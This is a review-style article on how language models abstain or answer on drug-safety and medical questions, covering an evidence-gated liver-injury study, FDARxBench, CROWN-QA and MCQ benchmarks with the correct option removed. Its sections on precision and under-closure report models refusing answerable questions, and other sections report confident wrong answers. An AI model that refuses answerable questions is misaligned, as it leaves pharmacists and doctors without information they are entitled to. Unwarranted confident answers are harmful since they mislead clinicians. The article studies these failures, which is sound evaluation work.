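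Other reports on bupivacaine leave several questions for the classification step to settle. PubMed has no abstract for the case report by Ahmed, Patel and colleagues (2020), *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Caused by Bupivacaine*, so a search of titles and abstracts finds a firm claim about the cause but no details to check it against. Lee and Kwak (2018), in *A liver transplant recipient with possible bupivacaine-induced liver injury*, describe a man whose transplant was 13 years earlier, which makes other causes harder to rule out. Flood, Tananbaum and colleagues (2024) title their report *Possible Bupivacaine Induced Hepatitis Following Wide Awake, Local Anesthesia, No Tourniquet*, but write in the abstract that laboratory tests and a biopsy "confirmed" drug-induced hepatitis. Their patient had a local injection for hand surgery, not an infusion over several days. If bupivacaine did cause the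 hepatitis, the case weakens the distinction between these two uses, which LiverTox drew from literature up to 2017.

It isn't obvious which of these reports should count as direct evidence. Under the protocol, the pipeline classifies them and gives the model the classification along with the text.

### Complete abstention, by instruction

All five models abstained in every repeat on all 38 drugs without direct evidence in the packet, for a total of 570 abstentions. When answering from memory, the same models had abstained on these drugs at most a third of the time. The prompt also allowed an "uncertain" rating without the abstention flag, but no model used it.

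To score 100 percent, the models only had to read a count of zero and apply the rule to abstain. The pipeline had already determined that an abstract about hepatitis patients was not evidence against the drug. A computer program that ignored the abstracts and printed "abstain" whenever the count was zero would have earned the same score. Shi and colleagues describe the result as adherence to a protocol rather than self-restraint.

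The closed-book rates measure spontaneous abstention, which the prompt allows but does not require. The rates with the packets measure instructed abstention, which the prompt requires. The difference between them does not show how much more careful a model becomes when it has documents, because the documents, the count and the rule were all added at the same time.

Measuring whether a model follows instructions is still useful, because a hospital that builds a drug-information tool needs to know that the model will not add an opinion when the rules forbid it. Models do sometimes break rules. Two of the closed-book answers cited one of the forbidden databases, though none of the evidence-gated answers did.

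The perfect score also comes from only 38 drugs. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no lapses is compatible with lapses on up to about 8 percent of similar drugs. Even that bound assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose these drugs as a stress test.

### When the packet held direct evidence

The nine drugs with direct evidence, which account for 27 answers per model, test whether the protocol makes models abstain even when they could give a useful answer. No model abstained on any of these drugs. The models differed in how often they chose a definite category (low, moderate or high) and how often they called the risk uncertain. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Shi and colleagues published.

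| Model | Definite category on drugs with direct evidence (of 27 answers) | Answers that cited a record (of 141) | Citing answers that matched the supplied evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24 (88.9%) | 110 | 110 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 (100%) | 98 | 98 (100%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26 (96.3%) | 34 | 31 (91.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 (96.3%) | 115 | 112 (97.4%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7 (25.9%) | 120 | 119 (99.2%) |

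Qwen called the risk uncertain in 20 of its 27 answers. This may have been reasonable given how little evidence the packets contained, although it looks like a weakness next to the other models. There were 13 direct records for nine drugs, so at least five of the drugs had only one. A doctor with a single case report might well say "uncertain", and it is not clear that Claude did better by choosing a definite category every time.

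The nine drugs were also a mixed group, four of them older positives. Every model abstained on exactly 21 of its 30 answers about the negative controls, which implies that three of the ten controls also had direct evidence. The other two drugs must have been recent or little-known. The study's reported range of 92 to 100 percent abstention on the 25 recent drugs does not fit these counts. If no model abstained on those two drugs, abstention could not exceed 23 in 25, or 92 percent. Perhaps the range counts some "uncertain" answers as abstentions.

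Every PubMed identifier that a model cited was in the packet for that question. This is a useful result because language models are known to invent references, although a real reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows. Qwen cited records in 120 answers, while Gemini did so in only 34 of its 141. At most 27 of Qwen's 120 citing answers could have concerned drugs with direct evidence, so at least 93 were abstentions that cited background records. A reader could use those citations to check what the packet contained.

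High agreement with the supplied evidence grade does not show that a model can judge how strong a record is, because the prompt had already given the class of each record and a model could copy it. The models disagreed with the supplied grade in 7 of 477 citing answers. Gemini's lower agreement percentage comes from three disagreements, the same number as DeepSeek had. Windisch (2026) found that models followed the stated results of trial abstracts almost perfectly even after the researchers had reversed those results. Shi and colleagues also collected nine answers per model on awkward records, such as cases where the patient took more than one suspect drug. This sample is too small to compare the models, but it included errors in weighing indirect or conflicting evidence.

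With the packets, confident low-risk answers about the older positives almost disappeared. Qwen gave them for one drug and the other models for none. Most of the drop follows from the rule, which barred reassurance about the eight of the twelve drugs that had a count of zero. Only the other four drugs show how the models responded to evidence of harm. On those, the models mostly stopped giving confident reassurance, and some rated the risk much higher.

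GPT-5.5 gave six high-risk ratings, on bupivacaine, cetirizine and losartan. Gemini gave five, all among its six answers on cetirizine and losartan. Shi and colleagues regard these ratings as acceptable because all three drugs have positive reference labels and had direct clinical evidence in the packet. But a sensible doctor might call cetirizine low-risk, as with some of the other positives. The study counts over-warning only on the negative controls, so a high-risk rating of cetirizine does not count.

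The packet may have contributed to these ratings. It contains reports of people who were injured, and its direct evidence can be as little as one case report, with no figure for how many people took the drug safely. A model answering from memory can consider that cetirizine is widely used and that liver damage from it is very rare. The protocol forbids using this knowledge, which would keep a warning in proportion when a widely used drug has only a few published cases.

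### Which part of the prompt does the work

The full protocol adds several things to a closed-book prompt at once. To separate their effects, Shi and colleagues retested all 47 drugs on DeepSeek and Qwen with altered prompts. The article gives the direction of the results but not the rates.

| Prompt | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger wording | The drug's name and firmer language about uncertainty, but no documents | More abstention than in ordinary closed-book mode, but some low-risk answers about positive drugs remained |
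| Abstracts without classes | PubMed snippets, with no indication of which were direct evidence | Substantially more abstention on drugs without direct evidence |
| No explicit count | Snippets with their classes, but no number of direct records | Close to the full protocol |
| Full protocol | Snippets, classes, count and rule | Abstention on all 38 drugs in the main experiment |

Asking a model to be more careful helped a little. Stronger wording does not identify which drugs lack evidence, so the model has to rely on its own estimate of its knowledge, which was sometimes wrong for the positive drugs.

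Removing the count changed little, but the snippets were still labeled by class, so a model that saw none marked as direct evidence could work out that the count was zero. The result shows that the models didn't react only to the digit 0, but not whether they relied on the pipeline's classification or on their own reading of the snippets.

The prompt with unclassified abstracts comes closest to testing whether a model can recognise missing evidence, because the model had to identify from the snippets that none of them connected the drug to liver damage. Abstention still rose substantially, which suggests that DeepSeek and Qwen can do some of the pipeline's work themselves. But if the prompt still told them to abstain without direct evidence, they had to recognise the gap but not choose how to respond. A model may also abstain because a packet looks short or off-topic, without having checked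 whether any record implicates the drug.

A better test would use prompts in which the count and the records disagree. For example, a prompt could report zero direct records but include a snippet describing three patients with jaundice after bupivacaine. The model should point out the mistake if it reads the evidence, but will abstain if it only follows the rule. None of the study's prompts contained such a conflict, although a pipeline that misclassifies records would produce it in ordinary use.

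The researchers also ran the same two models at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.2 to check whether this randomness setting affected the results. DeepSeek made the same decision about abstaining in 93.8 percent of matched pairs and Qwen in all of them. Qwen's risk category was less consistent, matching in 81.2 percent of pairs. Small differences between prompts could therefore be noise, at least for risk categories, but noise of this size would not explain abstention on all 38 drugs.

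### Adding the reference labels to the packet

If a model abstains every time the count is zero, the protocol may simply have made it unwilling to answer. Shi and colleagues tested this, again with DeepSeek and Qwen, by adding a block of reference-label evidence to the packets for the 32 drugs whose labels were resolved. Neither model abstained on any of these drugs once the evidence was added, and both still cited only material in the packet.

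So the abstentions depended on what the packet contained. The test does not show that the models judged the new evidence well, because the added block nearly stated the answer. By a lenient measure based on the risk score, the models' answers matched the label 92.9 to 100 percent of the time for positive drugs and 85.2 to 100 percent for negative ones. A stricter measure required a moderate or high category for positive drugs. DeepSeek met it in all 42 answers, but Qwen met it in only 11 of 42 (26.2 percent).

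Qwen rarely put a positive drug in the moderate or high category, even when the packet contained a curated verdict on it. This makes its earlier "uncertain" ratings harder to explain as caution about thin evidence. Yet Qwen had been the most likely of the five models to answer from memory. Its caution seems to depend more on the kind of prompt than on how much is known about the drug, so testing it in only one mode would give a misleading idea of how it behaves in the other.

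### What the search missed

The protocol depends on the count of direct evidence given in the prompts, which was sometimes wrong. After the main experiment, Shi and colleagues searched PubMed titles and abstracts again for all 47 drugs. The search returned 1,804 rows, which strict filters reduced to 78 records that the packets might have missed. The researchers judged each record by hand and accepted 18 as direct evidence. These concerned five drugs for which the prompts had given a count of zero.

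The packets therefore contained direct evidence for 9 of the 14 drugs that had such evidence in titles and abstracts (64.3 percent). They included 13 of the 31 direct records (41.9 percent), so the search missed more than half. All 13 qualified under a broad definition of direct evidence, and 10 also qualified under a stricter definition that accepted only clinical or population studies.

The true share of missed drugs is probably higher, because the audit covered the same titles and abstracts as the original search, not full articles, product labels or spontaneous reports. The 14 therefore exclude any drug whose evidence appears only in those sources or in an abstract that both searches overlooked.

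Each model abstained in all three of its answers on each of the five drugs, which makes 15 abstentions per model and 75 of the 570 overall. About one abstention in eight therefore resulted from a failed search. Four of the five drugs were older positives, where a failed search could do the most harm. Eight of the twelve older positives had direct evidence in PubMed, but the packets contained it for only four of those eight.

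The fifth drug was primaquine. *Primaquine in glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency* reports the sort of finding that can complicate the drug's clean record, whether or not the audit counted this trial. The investigators gave rising doses to 24 volunteers with this inherited enzyme deficiency and stopped the drug early in two because of raised aminotransferases. That is weak evidence of danger compared with decades of use, but one direct record is enough to change the count and therefore which answers a model may give. Until the search finds such a record, the model must not call primaquine low-risk. Afterwards it may choose any category, and the only records in the packet marked as direct evidence point towards harm.

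Users can't tell an abstention caused by a failed search from one caused by a real lack of published evidence. Searching for side effects is also hard for people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 methods paper, states that nobody had yet established the best strategy for finding reports of them, and recommends combining methods to miss fewer studies. Shi and colleagues want future versions to search full articles and product labels, and to keep measuring how much the search misses. They did not rerun the models with the 18 extra records, so we don't know how the models would have responded to them.

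### Two experts on 15 abstentions

The two experts who reviewed the closed-book answers also reviewed 15 abstentions from the evidence-gated mode. Both judged that the model was right to abstain in all 15. Shi and colleagues take this as support for the protocol's logic.

The verdict seems inconsistent with the reviewers' judgments of the 24 low-risk answers from memory, where only the two about bupivacaine led either reviewer to think the model should have abstained. Different drugs may explain part of the contrast, if the 15 abstentions included more obscure ones. But the reviewers may also have judged each response on its own terms. Judged that way, an abstention that refers to an empty evidence packet looks correct, and so does a sensible summary of what most doctors believe about losartan.

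The reviewers could not look anything up, so they also could not catch a failed search. If any of the 15 abstentions concerned primaquine or one of the four missed positives, the reviewers approved an abstention that a better search would have prevented.

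## Questions that a product label does not answer

In the evidence-gated protocol, the model received an outside signal of whether its packet contained direct evidence. When a pharmacist pastes a product label into a chatbot, there is no such signal, so the model has to recognize that the label does not answer her question and then determine what the missing information means. Two benchmarks from 2026 test these steps separately. FDARxBench includes questions about information that a product label does not contain, and CROWN-QA tests whether a model can identify when the absence of a mention justifies answering "no".

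### Writing questions without answers

Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, worked with FDA staff who assess generic drugs. They took 700 product labels at random from the FDA's online collection and produced 17,223 questions of three kinds:

- 9,888 factual questions that one section answers, such as the starting dose of a drug
- 3,400 "multi-hop" questions that need facts from two sections
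- 3,935 questions that the product label does not answer, which a model should refuse

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote many of the answerable questions from passages in the product labels. For the unanswerable ones, the researchers started with templates, such as one asking what level of a laboratory marker should prompt a doctor to start a drug. They filled the blank in each template with a medical term that a keyword search did not find in that drug's label, and a language model then reworded the question to sound more natural.

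One of the resulting questions is "How should BNP be monitored in patients taking New Day?" BNP is a blood marker of heart failure, and New Day is an emergency contraceptive. The product label does not mention BNP, so the model should refuse to answer.

A keyword search can miss a synonym, so a language model also checked that each refusal was correct. The researchers compared this check with the consensus of human annotators on ten unanswerable questions. The model agreed with the humans on seven and rejected the other three, which the humans had accepted. Losing good questions does less damage to a benchmark than keeping bad ones, but ten questions are a small sample.

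A more serious weakness is that many of these questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable. FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), the announcement of a talk about the benchmark, describes the questions to refuse as "impossible or nonsensical". Xiong and colleagues published an FDA assessor's ratings of 50 questions, nine of which appear from their wording to come from the templates for unanswerable questions. The assessor rated eight of the nine irrelevant to reviewing the drug, including one about when to start an antihistamine based on a heart-rhythm measurement.

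A model could refuse such a question without reading the product label, because it has learned that emergency contraception has nothing to do with heart failure. Suppose the pharmacist instead asks how often a drug causes liver failure, and the label mentions raised liver enzymes but not liver failure. Her question is sensible, and a model could make up an answer from the information about liver enzymes. A high refusal rate on the benchmark would not show that the model can handle her question.

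### Refusals and needless refusals

Xiong and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, and five open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered without any source text, from the passages used to write the question, or from the whole product label, which was split into numbered passages that they had to cite.

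Only the prompt with the whole product label included instructions for refusing, with a fixed reply to use if the document did not contain the answer. The models were therefore following instructions when they refused, as in the evidence-gated protocol. But no pipeline specified which questions to refuse, so the models had to recognize for themselves when the answer was missing.

The researchers report refusal rates only for this setting. A closed-book rate would be hard to interpret, because a model cannot identify from memory every term missing from a particular document. It might still say that nobody needs to monitor BNP after emergency contraception, and most doctors would agree. If it gave that answer when supplied with the product label, the benchmark would probably mark it wrong, because the label does not support the claim.

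When given the whole product label, the models refused most of the unanswerable questions. The researchers describe recall, the share of these questions that a model refuses, as uniformly high, and one model refused 96.6 percent. The models differed more in precision, the share of a model's refusals that are correct.

The paper treats precision as a measure of resistance to invented answers. But if the benchmark counts refusals in the usual way, an invented answer lowers recall, while a needless refusal lowers precision. Suppose that a model refuses 97 percent of the 3,935 unanswerable questions and 10 percent of the 13,288 answerable ones. It makes 3,817 correct refusals and 1,329 needless ones, so its precision is

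3,817 / (3,817 + 1,329) = 74%

This model almost never invents an answer, but about a quarter of its refusals would be unnecessary. An assessor would therefore have to search the product label herself after every refusal.

Scores on the answerable questions also suggest that needless refusals were a problem. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to judge whether answers were correct. The models did much better with the right passages than from memory, but their accuracy fell when they had to find those passages in the whole product label. ROUGE-L, a cruder measure, scores how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, from 0 to 1. On factual questions, the eight models with published scores got 0.12 to 0.28 from memory, 0.50 to 0.58 with the right passages, and 0.39 to 0.41 with the whole product label. On multi-hop questions, GPT-5.1 scored 0.28 from memory and 0.29 with the whole product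 label.

This measure penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference answers, and it probably favours GPT-4o-mini, which wrote many of them. It also gives a low score to any refusal of an answerable question. Only the prompt with the whole product label gave models the option to refuse, so such refusals may explain part of the drop. The rest could come from wrong answers or from models missing passages in a long document.

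The automatic grader's instructions include an example in which the product label lists several groups of patients who must not take potassium citrate, and a model replies that the label "does not clearly specify" who they are. The instructions classify this reply as "not attempted", the same category as "I don't know". But the reply makes a false claim about the label, and a pharmacist who believed it might stop looking for a warning that is there.

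Language models were known to have trouble noticing missing text before these benchmarks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked them to identify the missing lines. The best model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed lines and false alarms, was 71.2 percent. They suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which connects parts of a text with one another, has nothing to connect to where a line is missing.

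### When a missing mention justifies "no"

FDARxBench accepts either a refusal to answer an unanswerable question or a statement that the product label does not contain the information. The statement is more useful to an assessor, but it is a guess unless the model was given the whole product label.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, made this difference the subject of CROWN-QA. In every question, the fact asked about is missing from the text supplied to the model. The model has to choose between "no" (which the benchmark calls "certified negative") and "unknown". "No" is correct only if the evidence meets two conditions:

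1. The evidence is complete for whatever it covers.
2. What it covers includes everything the question asks about.

The second condition is S(q) ⊆ S(E), which means that the scope of the evidence, S(E), includes the scope of the question, S(q). If an antibiotic is missing from a complete list of the antibiotics a hospital stocks, a pharmacist can conclude that the hospital doesn't stock it. The same list can't show that the hospital doesn't stock a certain painkiller, because painkillers are outside its scope. A list of the 20 most used antibiotics fails the first condition, so it can't rule out a less used one.

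Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence does not support that answer. In questions about drug risk, this resembles unsupported reassurance. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the evidence does support a "no", which is a form of needless abstention.

The benchmark's main score gives equal weight to the two correct answers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − under-closure rate) + (1 − over-closure rate)]

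A model that always answers "unknown" never over-closes but always under-closes, so it scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 50 percent. Always answering "no" also scores 50 percent. The equal weighting matters because "unknown" is the correct answer to two-thirds of the questions based on real documents. If the score were a plain count of correct answers, always answering "unknown" would score 67 percent on those questions.

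### Small models on synthetic records

Min and colleagues tested three small models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen has about 9 billion parameters, Gemma has about 12 billion, and Haiku is from Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line. Larger models may behave differently.

The synthetic part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of questions. Within each pair, the question and the listed facts are identical, and only the description of what the record covers changes. In one example, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with a certain phrase in its title, and neither version of the record lists such a paper. The answer is "no" when the listed titles come from the "master index" and "unknown" when they come from a "highlights digest".

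The table gives the over-closure rate first and the under-closure rate second for each model and prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule given | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if unsure | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
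| Rule and a second check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Scope form | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Scope form and reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Without the rule, every model made unlicensed denials more often than needless abstentions. Even then, the prompt included a question about whether the missing fact justified a negative answer, which drew attention to the problem. A person who simply asks a chatbot a question gives no such hint, and the benchmark does not measure how models answer in that case.

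The rule improved balanced accuracy for all three models, and reasoning improved it further. But telling a model to answer "unknown" if unsure partly replaced one kind of error with the other. Qwen's over-closure rate fell from 26.9 to 13.0 percent, while its under-closure rate more than doubled. The same instruction helped Gemma with little downside, perhaps because Gemma had answered "no" so readily.

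The last two prompts asked the model to fill in a form. It had to write down the scope of the question, then the scope and completeness of the evidence, and finally whether the evidence covered the question. When the final judgment was wrong, the researchers looked for the first mistake in the form. Most often, the model had misdescribed what the evidence covered, which was the first mistake in 45 to 72 percent of wrong judgments, depending on the model.

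The models did worst on partial records when only the name of the source indicated that something was missing, as with the "highlights digest". Under the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" for at most 27.9 percent of these records, and Gemma did so for none under three of those prompts. The models usually answered the matching complete records correctly, so they seem to have treated a list as complete unless the text clearly stated otherwise.

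"Canonical register", one of the names for a complete source, does not strictly guarantee that nothing is missing, so a cautious reader might answer "unknown". This ambiguity would be a good defence of a model that treated a complete source as incomplete, but it does little to excuse models that treated a "briefing summary" as complete.

### Three excerpts from one product label

Min and colleagues also used real documents, including product labels from DailyMed, a US government website. Each of the 267 sets of drug questions combines one question with three different excerpts. In the published example, the question is whether Section 5 (Warnings and Precautions) of an atropine label dated 10 March 2026 contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". None of the excerpts contains the phrase.

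The first excerpt contains all of Section 5 and covers the question, so the answer is "no".

The second excerpt is also complete, but it covers only subsection 5.2, on raised blood pressure. The phrase could be in 5.1 or 5.3, so the answer is "unknown".

The third excerpt is the Highlights, a short summary at the front of the product label. It includes a statement that the Highlights do not contain all the information needed to use the drug. The answer is again "unknown", even though a reader might expect a summary to mention any important warning.

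The next table gives the error rates for the drug questions, calculated from the published rates of correct answers. Errors on the full section are under-closure, and errors on the other two excerpts are over-closure.

| Model | Prompt | Full section | One subsection | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No rule given | 75.3% | 0% | 0% |
| | Rule given | 91.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Rule and reasoning | 5.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
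| | Scope form | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| | Scope form and reasoning | 4.5% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No rule given | 13.5% | 58.8% | 81.3% |
| | Rule given | 0.7% | 75.7% | 80.1% |
| | Rule and reasoning | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |
| | Scope form | 8.6% | 0% | 4.1% |
| | Scope form and reasoning | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | No rule given | 0.7% | 89.5% | 0.7% |
| | Rule given | 0% | 58.4% | 1.1% |
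| | Rule and reasoning | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | Scope form | 2.2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| | Scope form and reasoning | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |

With no rule, the models failed in different ways. Qwen answered "unknown" to almost everything, including three-quarters of the questions that came with the full section. Haiku usually answered "no", even when the Highlights stated that they were incomplete. Gemma took account of that statement but treated a single subsection as if it were all of Section 5.

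Stating the rule without asking for reasoning did not fix these problems. Qwen answered "no" even less often, and its balanced accuracy fell to 54.3 percent, barely above the score for always abstaining. Haiku improved on the full section but got worse on the subsection. Qwen's results here also differ sharply from those on the synthetic records, where it over-closed more often than it under-closed. Another Qwen model was similarly inconsistent between the two modes of the liver-injury study.

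When the models were also told to reason step by step, most of the errors disappeared. Haiku had the highest remaining error rate, 15.0 percent on the Highlights. This is encouraging for anyone building a tool around a small model, because the instruction is easy to add.

But these excerpts are clearly only parts of a label. The subsection has numbered headings at both ends, and the Highlights include a statement that they are incomplete. In a similar test on real lists of conference papers, the researchers left some titles out of one version without an explicit warning. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Qwen wrongly answered "no" for 33.5 percent of these shortened lists, Haiku for 72.2 percent and Gemma for 96.6 percent.

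Many drug-information tools would give a model text that resembles those shortened lists. A tool may search a product label and pass on only the few passages that best match the question. *FDARxBench* includes a setting like this, with five passages that may come from several sections and no note of what the search left out. A model that concludes from those five passages that "the product label does not mention liver failure" has over-closed, unless the tool has also checked the rest of the document. The tool could at least mark the excerpt as incomplete, as the Highlights are marked.

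### From the section to the drug

Min and colleagues allow a "no" only within the coverage stated in the evidence. For the atropine question, "no" therefore means only that one phrase does not appear in one section of one version of a document. It would still be correct if the section contained the same warning in other words, such as "reduced kidney function".

If the pharmacist asks more broadly whether the product label warns about kidney disease at all, Section 5 is no longer enough, because the warning could be in Section 8, which covers use in particular groups of patients. Giving the model the whole label would solve this. But the model would need more than the label to answer whether atropine can harm people with kidney disease.

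A question about what a drug can do covers every harm it causes, including those nobody has noticed yet, but a product label covers only what companies and regulators have found and chosen to include. Even a complete label therefore does not meet the second condition, so the correct answer under the rule is "unknown". The trials behind a new label may easily have missed a rare injury, by the rule of three. The evidence-gated protocol bans reading a lack of evidence as safety for the same reason.

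The FDA updates its product label data weekly, so a "no" that was correct in March can be wrong in April.

But the rule is too strict to be much use to a doctor when it is applied to the drug itself. No document lists every harm a medicine can cause, so a model that followed the rule would have to answer "unknown" for any harm the document did not mention, even after decades of safe use. Doctors can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing warning, and they can take more when the product label would be more likely to mention the harm if it were real.

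Suppose that p is the chance that the drug causes a certain harm, as judged before anyone reads the product label, and m is the chance that the product label would mention the harm if the drug did cause it. Assume also that it never lists a harm that the drug does not cause. If the harm is missing, the chance that the drug causes it is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that, before checking the label, there is a 10 percent chance that a drug causes a particular harm. If the drug is old and widely used, and its label would have a 90 percent chance of listing the harm if the drug caused it, then a label that doesn't mention the harm lowers the chance to about 1 percent. For a drug that went on sale eight months ago, the chance of listing a real harm might be only 30 percent, and a missing mention lowers the chance of harm only to about 7 percent. These figures are invented, and the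 calculation ignores the fact that real labels list some harms the drug may not cause, but a missing warning is clearly stronger evidence against the harm for the older drug.

CROWN-QA's "no" corresponds to an m of 100 percent, which makes the chance zero. That is reasonable when the question is whether a phrase occurs in a section the model has read in full. When the question is whether a drug causes harm, m is always lower, but the benchmark allows only two answers, and "probably not" isn't one of them.

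A careful answer to the pharmacist would address the two questions separately. It could say that the current product label does not list liver failure, but that the drug is too new for the omission to be very reassuring. In FDARxBench, the first statement would count as a correct refusal. The second is more useful to her, but neither benchmark tests whether a model would include it.

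## Medical questions with the correct answer removed, and why models still answer

The best models now answer almost every question correctly on some medical exams. The top score on Vals AI's *MedQA*, a leaderboard for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was 96.5 percent in April 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on it. But every question on such an exam includes a correct option, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would decline to answer when it should. Several research groups have therefore removed the correct option and counted how often models pick one of the wrong ones.

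### An overdose question without its antidote

In an invented example of the test, an exam asks what to give a woman who took a large overdose of acetaminophen ten hours ago. The options are acetylcysteine, naloxone, flumazenil and activated charcoal. The correct answer is acetylcysteine, the antidote that protects the liver. Naloxone reverses opioids, and flumazenil reverses sedatives such as diazepam. Activated charcoal binds a drug that is still in the gut, so it would have helped in the first hour or two but does little after ten.

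The researcher replaces acetylcysteine with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model passes if it chooses the new option and fails if it chooses any of the three remaining treatments. The false-action rate is the share of such questions it fails, and the abstention rate is the share it passes.

Strictly speaking, the new option is untrue, because the question contains all the information a toxicologist needs and only the correct answer is missing from the list. A model that can recall acetylcysteine has no accurate option to choose, whereas "none of these" would be accurate. Charcoal raises a different problem because it is a real treatment for the same overdose, but here it would be given too late. In some exam questions the best remaining option may be defensible, so choosing it would not clearly be a mistake.

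### How often models picked a wrong answer

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) takes its title from the familiar medical error of settling on a diagnosis too early. The researchers took 500 MedQA questions, deleted the correct answer from half of them and shuffled the two halves together. They did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They did not tell the models that some questions had no correct answer, but the models could always leave the choice empty and give a code for abstaining.

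The table gives false-action rates under an ordinary prompt and under a "safety prompt", which added a rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
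| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The age of the models does not explain the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, all released in the first half of 2025, were already old when the tests ran from November 2025 to April 2026. But Claude Opus 4.7, which was among the newest of the five, had the highest rates under the ordinary prompt.

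In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced each correct answer with the "insufficient information" option from the example above and asked each model how confident it was.

| Model | Release | Abstention | Mean confidence | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
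| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | May 2024 | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |

A model that picked at random among the four options would abstain 25 percent of the time, so GPT-5 did worse than chance. The best abstention rate came from GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when the paper appeared in August 2026. The study also tested LLaMA-3-8B, but the published figures for that model are inconsistent because they show more confident wrong answers than total wrong answers.

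GPT-5 looks better when we account for its confidence. About 69 percent of GPT-4o's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 23 percent of GPT-5's. A hospital could stop most of GPT-5's errors by programming a tool to withhold any answer below that level. The tool would probably withhold many correct answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence on unaltered questions was only 0.81.

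*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQAbstain, a benchmark that deletes the correct answer and adds an "I abstain" option, which the prompt presents as a safety-critical decision with consequences for patients. Models rarely abstained, even when the question was hidden too. In the overdose example, a model would then see only three treatments and the option to abstain, so if it picked naloxone, it could not be relying on any medical evidence.

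Newer models still answer unanswerable questions, at least when the questions are hard. On every benchmark in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate of the models compared. Even so, it answered 54 percent of the unanswerable questions on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images, but only 17 percent of those on QuALITY, a reading test that supplies the passage.

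### Could the models have known better?

A model that chooses charcoal may not know about acetylcysteine. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, distinguished not knowing the answer from failing to reject the remaining options. They first gave each model the intact questions several times, then deleted the correct answers and looked only at the questions the model had got right every time. They also left out questions on which a remaining option might be valid.

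Their questions were mostly in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that a wrong choice would lose a point. Even so, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10.2 percent of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4 percent.

GPT-5-mini did so on 12.8 percent of the mathematics questions and on 42.2 percent of questions from a mixture of subjects. Kim and Jung warn against comparing the two sets directly because they differ in size and in the number of options. Still, the gap is in the expected direction, since a calculation that gives 14 rules out 12 and 16, while a medical option can be nearly right.

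The models score high on ordinary MedQA, so ignorance can't be the main reason for false-action rates as high as 81 percent. It is harder to tell how much of the rest comes from options like charcoal, which a doctor might partly defend.

### Options, size and instructions

The wording of the abstention option can change the result by more than the choice of model. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and tested 17 models from families including Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT. On difficult cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, but "I don't know" only 25 percent of the time and "I need assistance" 20 percent. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" in about 30 percent of cases.

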